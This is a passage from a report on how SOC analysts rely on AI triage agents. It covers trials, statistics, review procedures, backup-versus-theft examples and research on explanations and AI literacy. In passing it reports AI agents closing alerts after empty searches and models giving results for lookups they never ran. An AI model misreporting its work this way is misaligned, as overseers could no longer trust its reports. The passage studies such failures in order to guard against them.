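On these figures, following the benign verdicts did more harm than good only if catching one attack is worth more than correctly clearing about 14 harmless emails. In the trial, analysts got four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email. Their pay, which ranged from $35 to $85 for those who finished in good faith, depended on those points and on speed, so following the agent was the sensible way to earn more.

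A SOC would usually value a caught attack at far more than 14 reviews. With the illustrative costs of $20 for a review and $20,000 for a missed attack, the ratio is 1,000, and following the agent would save about $80 per queue in unnecessary reviews but cost about $5,800 in missed attacks. At the ratio of ten that Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed, following the agent would still save slightly more than it cost. The true break-even ratio could be several times higher or lower than 14, because both differences come from about 50 people in each group.

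The break-even also depends on how often the agent's benign verdicts are wrong. In the example SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, the model closed about 1,950 harmless alerts for every attack it closed. If analysts reviewed those closures and followed them as much as in Bono's trial, the break-even would be about 1,400. That much deference loses money when one verdict in 20 is wrong, but here it would be roughly worthwhile even if a missed attack cost 1,000 times as much as a review.

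Bayes' rule gives a similar result for a single email. The control group called 83% of the planted attacks malicious, and 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had labelled correctly. An average analyst's suspicion therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.4 (0.83 / 0.35). After a benign verdict from the agent, the odds are 1 to 19. The analyst's suspicion raises them to about 1 to 8, a chance of 11%. Under the four-to-one scoring, calling an email malicious improves the expected score only if the chance of an attack is above 20%, so an analyst whose suspicion was no stronger than average should have accepted the agent's verdict. In a SOC where a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a review, an 11% chance is more than enough to justify a closer look.

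The exception is an analyst who finds strong evidence, such as a link to a fake login page on an unrelated domain. Such evidence multiplies the odds by far more than 2.4, so the agent's record on other emails is a poor reason to ignore it. The trial does not show how many of the 46% disregarded such evidence and how many had only a vague doubt or had barely looked.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It measures the first with *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a distance along the normal curve. On emails that the agent called benign, the control group had 83% hits and 35% false alarms, for a *d′* of about 1.3. The informed group had 54% hits and 14% false alarms, for a *d′* of about 1.2. Chance could easily produce a difference this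 small. The informed analysts seem to have been about as able as the control group to tell attacks from harmless emails, but they demanded more evidence before they contradicted the agent.

If analysts had stopped looking at the emails, a SOC would have to get them to look again. If they still look but need too much evidence before they disagree with the machine, it may help more to tell them how much harm a missed attack does, or to set their rewards to reflect that harm. The calculation uses group averages, so some analysts may have checked every email carefully while others checked none.

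### A trial in which the machine was probably always right

Bono planted errors because an analyst who copies a perfect agent looks like an excellent analyst. The best-known trial of a triage agent does not appear to have done this. In that trial, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, tested an agent made by Dropzone AI and published the results in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). According to its press release (2025), the Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work to investigate two alerts either with the agent or without AI. One alert concerned access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other failed logins to Microsoft accounts.

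The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the accuracy figures, which measure how often participants correctly decided whether the case needed further action. The times come from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*.

| | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the storage alert | 97% | 68% |
| Correct on the login alert | 85% | 63% |
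| Time on the storage alert | 58 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Time on the login alert | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports 86% and 81% for the group without AI, which would reduce the gains from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. The lower figures for that group are more likely to be right, because they match the gains of 22 to 29 points that the Alliance announced.

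The Cloud Security Alliance also scored each investigation against seven expected steps. Completeness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second among people working without AI, and by 16% among those with the agent. The Alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, but the two alerts were different, and part of the decline may have occurred because participants found the steps for the second, a login alert, less obvious.

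None of the Alliance's published accounts mentions a case in which the agent gave wrong advice. According to the report, as quoted in Virtualization Review, the study focused on escalated alerts in which people have to "validate a malicious finding". If both alerts called for action and the agent reached that conclusion, a participant could score full marks for accuracy by copying it. The trial would then show that people do better when given a correct answer, but it would not test how they respond to a wrong one.

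Both groups rated their confidence about equally, at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, and Virtualization Review suggests that the results therefore reflect efficiency and not over-reliance. Equal confidence cannot establish that, because someone who accepts a verdict without checking it may feel as sure as someone who has worked it out. If anything, the scores indicate a different problem, since the group without AI was about as confident as the group with the agent but got many more conclusions wrong.

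The study's funding is also a concern. Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study, while the Cloud Security Alliance says Dropzone supported the project without influencing its content. The gains in speed are large and may well be real, but 15% of participants still got the login alert wrong with the agent's help. If the agent's advice was right, they either rejected it or misunderstood it, which is the opposite of over-reliance. A description of those cases would have been more useful than another average.

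### What analysts keep from an agent's draft

Participants in the trials had no responsibility for the network they were judging. By contrast, Banstola and colleagues recorded what happened to 108 real tickets at the South Florida SOC when an agent drafted the report and an analyst had to close the ticket. Six analysts took part, all with at least six months' experience there, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts chose which alerts to give the agent.

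The analysts reused the agent's text more often than they accepted its judgement. They reused the draft in whole or in part on 98 tickets (91%), kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and kept its recommended action on 74 (69%). On the other 34 tickets, they deleted the recommendation and filed the report with no action, but usually left the rest of the draft alone. Median reuse, measured by words in common, was 94% on those tickets and 97% on tickets where the recommendation stayed.

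Analysts tended to either keep almost all of a draft or write their own report. On 59 tickets, at least 95% of the draft survived. On 28, less than 75% did. Even a report written from scratch typically shares about 50% of its text with the draft, because it has to mention the same machines and addresses. Analysts rarely argued with the agent. Only 17 tickets include any message to it after the opening request, most often a demand for the raw evidence.

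The published counts also make it possible to work out in which direction the analysts changed the verdicts:

| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | Kept | Made less serious | Made more serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious one. They overturned none of the 38 benign drafts and added no action that the agent had not recommended. Banstola and colleagues argue that the corrections ease the worry about excessive trust, which is true only for malicious and uncertain drafts. Any attack that the agent wrongly called benign would be among the 38 that analysts left unchanged. All 38 were quite likely harmless, since most queues contain so few real attacks. But no independent analyst re-examined the tickets, so the results do not show whether analysts agreed after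 careful review or showed the deference that Bono measured.

On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain. Often that was reasonable, because the analyst knew something the agent did not, such as how common student tunnels are on a university network. But a colleague who later reopens the ticket finds a firm verdict, with no sign that the evidence in the report left the question open and the analyst's local knowledge settled it. A model trained on closed tickets would learn from the same firm label.

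Analysts thought the agent saved them time. The two heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, and estimated that tickets took them 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively, by hand. The third analyst took 20.6 minutes, no faster than the estimate for a complex ticket. The estimates rely on memory, and analysts may have given the agent the tickets that suited it. Towards the end of the study, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using the researchers' name for the agent. That analyst may get less practice at judging alerts unaided.

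### Screenshots, wording and early mistakes

At first the South Florida agent described its search results in text. The text was correct, but analysts were reluctant to accept it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. On 28 May 2026 the researchers added screenshots of the pages behind each search, as analysts had always done in their own reports. The SOC's analysts used the agent on hardly any tickets in the four weeks before the change, and on 48% of tickets in the last four weeks measured.

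Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts adopt an agent's work when they can verify it quickly. Median reuse of the drafts rose from 50% to 96.7%, but only three tickets date from before the change, so that comparison is weak evidence by itself. The rise in use is more convincing and fits what the researchers saw and heard in the SOC. But other things changed over the same months, including the agent's instructions and the analysts on shift.

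A screenshot is useful evidence because the language model did not make it. The model at South Florida could produce only text, and a separate program captured the page. If a screenshot shows that 17 security tools flagged a domain, the analyst can be fairly sure that the lookup took place and returned that result. But a genuine screenshot can still show evidence that belongs to something else, as a screenshot of the lookup would have done for the malware that the agent wrongly said was on a Windows computer.

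Layout also affected reuse. Analysts could write their own instructions for the order of the agent's searches and the form of its report. Median reuse was 98.2% on tickets where they had done so, against 69.8% under the original instructions. When the researchers changed only the report's layout and kept the same searches and procedure, reuse reached 94.2%. The tickets were not randomly chosen, but the pattern suggests that a high reuse rate partly reflects how well a draft fits the expected format. A rise in how often a SOC's analysts accept an agent's drafts is therefore not proof that the verdicts have improved.

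The wording of a verdict may also affect whether an analyst accepts it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, gave people a simulated triage tool whose recommendations were sometimes misleading. Participants accepted firmly worded recommendations more often than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone as a reason. Long runs of confident recommendations also led them to accept later ones with less checking. An agent that writes with the same confidence whatever its evidence could therefore lead analysts to accept poorly supported verdicts.

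Malamas and Koutras also report that early errors had a lasting effect. Some participants who received misleading advice early on kept checking and overruling the tool even after its advice improved, while others gradually came to accept almost everything. In a SOC, the first week with a new agent would therefore be unusually important, because an early failure could leave analysts repeating all of the agent's work, and an early run of successes could leave them unprepared for a miss.

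This is weak evidence, however. Not all the participants were professional analysts, and Malamas and Koutras do not state how many there were. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same advice. If so, the early errors alone cannot explain why some participants stopped trusting the tool and others did not.

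## Reviewing an escalated case

An escalated case usually reaches the analyst with a verdict attached, and often with written reasons. The analyst has to find out whether the evidence supports that verdict before the next case has waited too long. The seven steps below are one way to do this. Some are supported by experiments, mostly on people who were not analysts, and others are only accepted practice.

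### Seven steps

1. **Form a first view from the raw alert.** Before opening the verdict, the analyst writes one line: attack, harmless or unsure, and the fact that would change that view. Experiments with lay people give this step some support, but the results are mixed. The view is never fully independent, because the analyst knows that something led to the escalation.
2. **Read the verdict.** The analyst notes the label, the stated confidence and the reasons separately, and marks where they conflict with the first view. Experiments show that people follow confident advice even when it is wrong, so the confidence deserves weight only if the SOC has checked its calibration.
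3. **Trace each claim to a log or tool result.** The result must concern the right machine, account and time. A claim with no result behind it is a guess. Experiments support this step where tracing is quick.
4. **List missing data.** For each empty search, the analyst asks whether the SOC collects the log at all and whether the search covered enough time. This is accepted practice. The attacks that agents dismissed in ALERT-BENCH after empty searches are a reason to do it, but not a test of whether it helps people.
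5. **Ask what harmless cause would look the same.** If the verdict is benign, the analyst asks what attack would look the same. The next task is to find a fact that would differ between the two. Medicine has a similar rule, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026): doctors consider another hypothesis before they accept a diagnosis. In a SOC this is accepted practice.
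6. **Decide.** The analyst closes the case, investigates further or acts at once. The cost of a review and the possible loss set the threshold, so a case that is probably harmless can still deserve more work. The support for this step is arithmetic.
7. **Record the reason.** Two or three sentences should name the fact that settled the case and anything that remains unknown. This too is accepted practice, and it has a risk. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, found that scrutiny shapes how security staff override AI, because they want a decision they can defend. If only disagreement with the model requires a written reason, agreeing becomes the easy choice. The rule should therefore apply to both.

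### Gathering facts in a fixed order

Analysts often skip whole kinds of evidence. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) watched five junior analysts at a commercial SOC carry out 400 investigations while thinking aloud. The analysts looked at what the affected machine had been doing in 97% of investigations, but they checked whether the alert was relevant to the customer, looked for related alerts and sought evidence of the attack itself in only about half. Several judged from memory how common an alert was, and only one looked up how often it had fired before.

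Kersten and colleagues recommend that analysts always check relevance first, then related alerts, then the machine's behaviour, and finally evidence of an attack. In their earlier work, the odds of classifying an alert correctly were 167% higher when analysts followed this order. An analyst who is otherwise right 60% of the time would be right 80% of the time by following it.

Kersten and colleagues then built a panel into the SOC's log platform that lists the four kinds of evidence, fills in the easy items and runs common searches at a click. A year later, four other junior analysts used it in 36 investigations. On attack alerts, they looked for related alerts every time, compared with half the time for analysts without the panel, and their median number of actions was 5.5 rather than 8. The groups were small and had different members. The researchers measured what analysts collected, not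 whether their verdicts were right.

The panel did not reduce the number of actions analysts took on harmless alerts. One analyst investigating possible data theft found that no connection had succeeded, so no data could have left, but still checked whether the outside address was malicious. Checking evidence in a fixed order helps an analyst notice gaps, but the analyst also has to recognise when one fact has settled the case.

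### A large transfer at night

Suppose that an analyst opens a case at 04:05 about FS-02, a file server at an engineering firm. Between 02:10 and 03:44, the server sent 180 GB over an encrypted connection to a large cloud storage provider, under an account named "svc-backup". A rule for large outbound transfers fired, and a scoring model gave the alert 0.93. A triage agent labelled it malicious, as probable data theft, for four reasons:

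- A very large amount of data left the server at night.
- The server had not contacted that address before.
- The account had behaved unusually.
- Encryption hid the contents.

The analyst reads the raw alert before opening the agent's report. There are no related alerts for the server or the account. The analyst's first view is "Unsure. Could be a backup. Whose storage is it?"

Then the analyst opens the report and checks the evidence for its four claims. The time and volume match the firewall log. The search for earlier contact covered only seven days, so the analyst searches four months and finds transfers of 171, 174 and 177 GB to the same address, each on the first Tuesday of a month. Today is also a first Tuesday. No tool result supports the claim about the account. The traffic is encrypted, but backup programs encrypt their traffic too, so this hardly changes the likelihood of an attack.

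Some data is still missing. The firewall recorded an address and a volume, but not which program sent the data or which customer of the storage provider received it. The obvious harmless cause is a monthly full backup, and the analyst can now look for facts that would separate a backup from a theft:

| Question | Where to look | If it is the backup | If it is theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a job send this data? | The backup system's job log | A full backup of FS-02 with the same times and volume | No job, or one that sent much less |
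| Which program sent it? | The record of programs run on FS-02 | The installed backup program | A copying tool or an unknown program |
| Who received it? | The firm's own cloud storage records | An upload of about 180 GB | No matching upload |
| Did anyone change the job? | Change records and the backup administrator | No change, or an approved one | A new destination that nobody approved |

The third question matters most because, if all 180 GB arrived in storage that the firm controls, this transfer did not send the data to an outsider. The time of night, the account's name and the choice of a well-known provider do not show whether the transfer was legitimate, because an intruder can copy all three.

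In this case every answer indicates that the backup triggered the alert. The analyst closes it as a benign trigger and writes: "This was the monthly full backup. The job log matches the firewall on time and volume. The upload is confirmed in our storage. The agent searched only seven days." If the transfer had still been running and the owner of the storage had been unknown, the analyst could have paused it while checking, because a late backup usually does far less harm than losing the remaining files.

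### A theft labelled as a backup

Suppose the same transfer happens on a Thursday, when only a small nightly backup is due. This time the agent labels it a benign scheduled backup because it used the backup account, started at the scheduled time and went to the usual provider. The case still goes to an analyst because the SOC reviews every transfer of this size.

All three of the agent's reasons are true. An intruder who has stolen the password for svc-backup can wait until 02:10 and send files to their own storage account at the same provider. An analyst who only confirms the agent's statements will therefore close the case.

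The raw alert looks the same as before, so the analyst starts with the same question of whose storage it is. The analyst then checks the agent's claim that the transfer matches a scheduled job. The schedule shows that a backup was due but not what it sent. The job log shows that the backup sent 4 GB, which leaves 176 GB unexplained. The record of programs on FS-02 shows a copying tool running from a temporary folder, and the firm's storage received only the 4 GB. The analyst passes the case to the incident team at once and disables the account.

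A more careful intruder might add a second destination to the real backup job. The usual backup program would then send the data at the scheduled time, and the job log would match the firewall log. Only the storage records and the change records would show the theft. The analyst should also phone the backup administrator, using a number from the staff directory, because the intruder may be reading the administrator's email.

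Analysts should verify reassuring claims first. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to inspect for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, partly because the models searched for the check and found it. Bono's trial suggests the same is true of people, since wrong "benign" labels had the clearer effect.

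Liu and Gao also tried having a model verify each note in a separate step. When the notes were falsely reassuring, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and not significant. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of flawed and repaired code, a model judged 10 pairs correctly without help but only 5 or 6 with a checklist, because it then called more of the code safe. Analysts may not react the same way, but completing a checklist does not replace finding a fact that distinguishes between the two explanations.

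### What explanations do

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 in *Too Much to Trust?*. Participants were willing to accept output from less accurate models if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. During triage, they wanted to see the suspicious items and next steps first, and rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions. One participant said that a percentage would mean more with "some context about how that percentage was generated".

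These are stated preferences, not measured decisions. Rastogi and colleagues also report a pilot in which explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% with basic explanations. This closer match is an improvement only if the model's confidence is justified, and the published results do not include how many verdicts were correct.

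*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) measured accuracy. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each judge 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of display.

| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
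| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The third display showed how the alert's priority would have differed under other conditions. For example, it would have been lower if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. This resembles step 5 of the procedure, and the result gives that step a little support. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

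Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the study cannot show whether explanations are better than none. Rajhans also does not state how often the recommendations were wrong. The higher scores could mean that participants caught more errors or that they followed good advice more often, and a SOC would need to know which.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, describe how an explanation could do harm. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI's advice was right half the time, and about half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the advice. Participants who found the AI more transparent were better at resisting wrong advice once the analysis accounted for their trust in the AI and their sense of who was responsible. But they also trusted the AI more and held it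 more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more changes from a right answer to a wrong one. In the statistical model, these harmful effects (+0.43) outweighed the benefit (−0.26).

Those figures concern how transparent the AI *seemed*, which Matschak and colleagues did not assign at random. For the explanations, which they did randomize, the correlation between getting one and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which chance could easily produce in a sample of 200. The danger is plausible, but the study is weak evidence that adding explanations made decisions worse.

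The strongest case for explanations comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five experiments with 731 people recruited online. In the first, participants had to choose the correct exit from a maze, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, and when the advice was wrong, that path went through a wall.

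In small and medium mazes, people followed wrong advice about as often with a drawn path as without one. In the largest mazes, the path reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the effort of doing the task themselves and the temptation to do neither. A drawn path saves little work in a small maze but a lot in a large one. Their later experiments fit this account, as over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check and also fell when correct answers earned more money.

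These results are compatible with the less encouraging ones. An explanation helps if it makes an error easy to find, but fluent reasons that take as long to check as the original investigation took mostly make the advice more persuasive. For the backup case, a useful report would link the claim "scheduled job" directly to the job log and show the volume from the log next to the volume from the firewall. The screenshots at the South Florida SOC served a similar purpose.

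However, every wrong path in the maze experiments crossed a visible wall, whereas the agent that labelled the theft as a backup made only true statements. Checking them one by one would have revealed no error. The analyst also had to work out what the agent had omitted, and an explanation can make that easy only if it lists the searches the agent did not run.

### Confidence displays

A confidence label is quicker to read than an explanation, but it gives the analyst no reasoning to check. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw an AI's answer to each labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but by only 2 when it was wrong with high confidence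 or right with low confidence. Participants adopted wrong answers that came with high confidence and rejected correct ones that came with low confidence.

The 20-point gain is probably more than a SOC could expect, because the "calibrated" answers in this experiment were always right when confidence was high and always wrong when it was low. A calibrated triage model is less helpful, because one in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence is wrong. An analyst can use the model's confidence to decide how much checking a case needs, but still has to check it.

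### Deciding before seeing the verdict

*Cognitive forcing functions* are designs that make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them. In the first, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In the second, they had to click to see the AI's answer, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

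| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, since people with no AI did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Total accuracy barely changed, so the designs must have lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%.

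Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. The forcing designs gained 19 points on wrong advice and lost about 5 on right advice. If the same figures held for a triage agent whose benign verdicts are wrong one time in 20, a SOC would lose about five correct closures for each extra attack it caught. That is worthwhile if a missed attack costs hundreds of times as much as a review. But the figures come from lay people looking at food, and the three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than the other two.

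Other results are less favourable. Fregosi and colleagues' participants all answered before seeing the AI's advice, and confident wrong advice still misled them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thinking. Writing down a first view may therefore be most helpful for analysts who are already inclined to check.

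People also find these designs harder to use. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants rated the complexity of the forcing designs at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 when the advice was shown immediately. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A busy analyst who dislikes the first-view box may defeat its purpose by typing "unsure" every time, which the software will accept.

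### Whether there is time

In the example SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, 244 reach an analyst. Taking thirty seconds to form a first view on each adds about two hours of work a day across the team. Thirty seconds is 5% of a ten-minute review and less than 1% of the 75 minutes that Kohgadai's respondents gave for a thorough investigation.

Tracing claims and looking for missing data take longer. If the complete review takes ten minutes, 244 cases need about 41 hours, or half the working day of a ten-person team with everyone on duty. At 75 minutes each, they would need 305 hours, far more than the team has in a day. Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees described skipping long explanations under pressure, and Ndichu and colleagues list delays to live investigations among the main obstacles to using explanations. Requiring every step for every case would probably lead to hurried notes and a longer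 queue.

However, software can collect the facts that settle common cases, as Kersten and colleagues' panel did, and an analyst can compare a job log with a firewall total in seconds when the two are side by side. Many cases also end early. For example, once the analyst has confirmed that all 180 GB arrived in the firm's own storage and that nobody changed the job, they have little reason to look up the address's reputation.

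The procedure is workable if analysts review cases more thoroughly when more could be lost. For every escalated case, they can form a first view and check the claim on which the verdict most depends. They can reserve the full set of steps for cases where the first view and the verdict disagree, important data is missing, or a mistake would be very expensive. If 200 cases take three minutes each and the other 44 take twenty, the total is about 25 hours, which a ten-person SOC could manage on most days.

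A SOC can also use its own cases to measure how deciding before seeing the agent's verdict affects the time analysts take and the errors they catch. It could hide the verdict at the start of a random share of reviews and show it immediately in the others. For a fair comparison, someone who has seen neither the agent's verdict nor the analyst's decision should judge which answers were right.

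## Whether knowing how models work improves decisions

Research on whether understanding a model improves people's decisions has had mixed results, and most of it involves doctors, students or members of the public rather than security analysts. Many people in the security industry reasonably want analysts to understand the models they work with. An analyst who knows that a score of 0.90 can mean a 4% chance of an attack, or that agents tend to close alerts after an empty search, ought to make better decisions than one who doesn't.

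### The claim as a chain

Learning how a model works can make an organisation safer only if it changes what analysts believe about the model. Those new beliefs must then affect when analysts rely on it, this must lead to fewer mistakes, and fewer mistakes must lead to fewer breaches.

| Link | Example in a SOC | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge changes beliefs | After a course, an analyst expects the agent to miss attacks when logs are missing | Experiments outside security |
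| Beliefs change reliance | The analyst repeats the agent's search before accepting "benign" | Mostly correlations, and a few small experiments |
| Reliance changes errors | The repeated search reveals an attack | Experiments with planted errors, including Bono's trial with analysts |
| Fewer errors mean fewer breaches | The SOC removes the intruder before any data leaves | Not measured in any of the studies below |

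Teaching analysts how a model works can have less effect at each step from understanding to action to result. Suppose a course convinces 60% of analysts that an empty search proves little, half of those analysts change what they do on a busy night, and a third of their extra checks find what the agent missed. The course would catch about one in ten of the missed attacks that reach an analyst (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33). That might still be worth a day of everyone's time, but it is far less than the 60% one might expect from a quiz at the end of the course.

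To test the first three links together, researchers would have to teach a random half of a group of analysts about a model, then compare how both halves triage alerts with known answers. None of the studies below used this design. Bono's trial comes closest because the analysts knew how often the agent's verdicts were right. They still missed many of the attacks it had labelled benign, but every analyst who saw verdicts also had the accuracy figures, so the trial does not show whether knowing them helped.

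### What practitioners understand

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe. The interviewees included analysts, engineers, managers and people who attack their own organisation to test its defences. All had to have practical experience with language models and a clear understanding of them, which the researchers checked with a survey.

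In the interviews, many participants acknowledged that they did not understand what the models can do. One engineer who described using language models every day said, "I'm not really sure what they do in the background". Another participant said that technical people, too, expect the models to do things they can't. If these people had passed a screening for clear understanding, a SOC should be wary of asking its staff to rate their own model literacy.

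Some participants were sure of explanations that are only partly right. About half blamed missing context when a model invented something. Missing context does explain some errors. For example, one manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information that the transfers were scheduled. But Elastic found that models also give results for lookups they never ran, which more context would not necessarily prevent. Thurner and colleagues warn that their participants, who were experts in security but not in language models, may have misjudged why the models failed.

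Participants rated over-reliance the most serious of the five risks that the researchers presented, mainly because it could lead them to miss attacks. They gave seven causes:

- Analysts who know less about security trust suggestions more than senior staff do.
- Constant use of a model weakens the ability to check independently.
- As trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically.
- Heavy workloads make the model's answer a tempting shortcut.
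- Exhausted analysts have less attention left for checking.
- A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation.
- Analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with a machine.

The first cause on this list is a lack of security knowledge, and none of the causes is ignorance of how models work. Model literacy might help with coherent explanations, since an analyst who knows that a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong verdict may be less impressed by the fluency. It seems less likely to help an analyst who is exhausted or has forty alerts waiting. One manager described people repeatedly skipping reviews because the tool had worked so far, until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Even someone who understood the model perfectly could form this habit.

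Interviewees also recommended safeguards that they often did not use. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, but only one reported using it. Several suggested training a model further on security data, but none had done so. Participants recommended running models on the organisation's own computers to prevent leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services. One security chief said that employees had forwarded data to their private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

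A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, although they knew the danger well enough to discuss it for an hour. A course that corrects false beliefs about the model would not solve this problem, because false beliefs did not cause it. Participants also proposed regular awareness training against over-reliance, but Thurner and colleagues record this as an idea that participants had not tried.

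### People who already know more about AI

Researchers can study AI literacy without teaching anyone, by measuring what people already know and comparing their decisions. Such studies are inexpensive and can be very large, but they can't show what a course would achieve, because people who have learned about AI on their own probably also differ from others in education, work and how much they enjoy checking things.

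The largest such study suggests that a little knowledge of AI can be associated with worse decisions. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries do an identification task in a national-security setting, aided by a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability.

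If training followed the same curve, a one-hour introduction could take an analyst from being wary of AI to trusting it too much. The survey does not establish this, because it did not follow people as they learned. Still, its results make it unsafe to assume that some training is always better than none.

People who know more about machine learning may rely on it less. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a 2021 study of clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues. Clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. This doesn't show that the familiar clinicians made better decisions, because they may have ignored good recommendations as well as bad ones.

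In an online programming experiment, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*) found that AI-literate participants took less of the AI's advice than less literate ones did. The difference was largest when the advice was bad, but it also appeared at other times, so only some of their mistrust was useful.

Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, measured reliance more directly. They asked 432 undergraduates at the University of Florida to work out what 14 short computer programs would print. An AI assistant gave an answer and its reasoning for each program, and six of the answers were deliberately wrong. Students accepted 86% of the wrong answers and rejected only 2% of the right ones. On average, they correctly accepted or rejected 62% of the answers, compared with the 57% they would have scored by accepting every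 one.

Before the task, the students rated their own understanding of AI and its limits. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.03) with how well they handled the advice. This is weak evidence that actual AI literacy doesn't help, because the ratings measured only what students thought they knew. Also, nearly all the students accepted nearly all the advice, which left little variation for literacy to explain.

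Literacy did make a small difference among students who trusted the assistant less than average. Using a fitted model, Pitts and colleagues estimated that students in this group with high literacy ratings scored about 4 percentage points better than those with low ratings, or half a problem out of 14. Among students with high trust, the difference disappeared. If the same happened in a SOC, where trust tends to grow during a long run of correct verdicts, any protection from literacy would be weakest when the agent finally made a mistake. But Pitts and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some students may have reported high trust because they had just accepted 14 answers.

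Knowing about AI can also make people more confident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people of every skill level overestimated how well they had done using ChatGPT, and AI-literate users overestimated more than novices did. Overestimating a result doesn't necessarily mean accepting a wrong answer, but an analyst who is too sure of a verdict has less reason to reopen the case. A SOC therefore can't treat analysts' confidence after a training course as a sign that the course worked.

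### Teaching people about models

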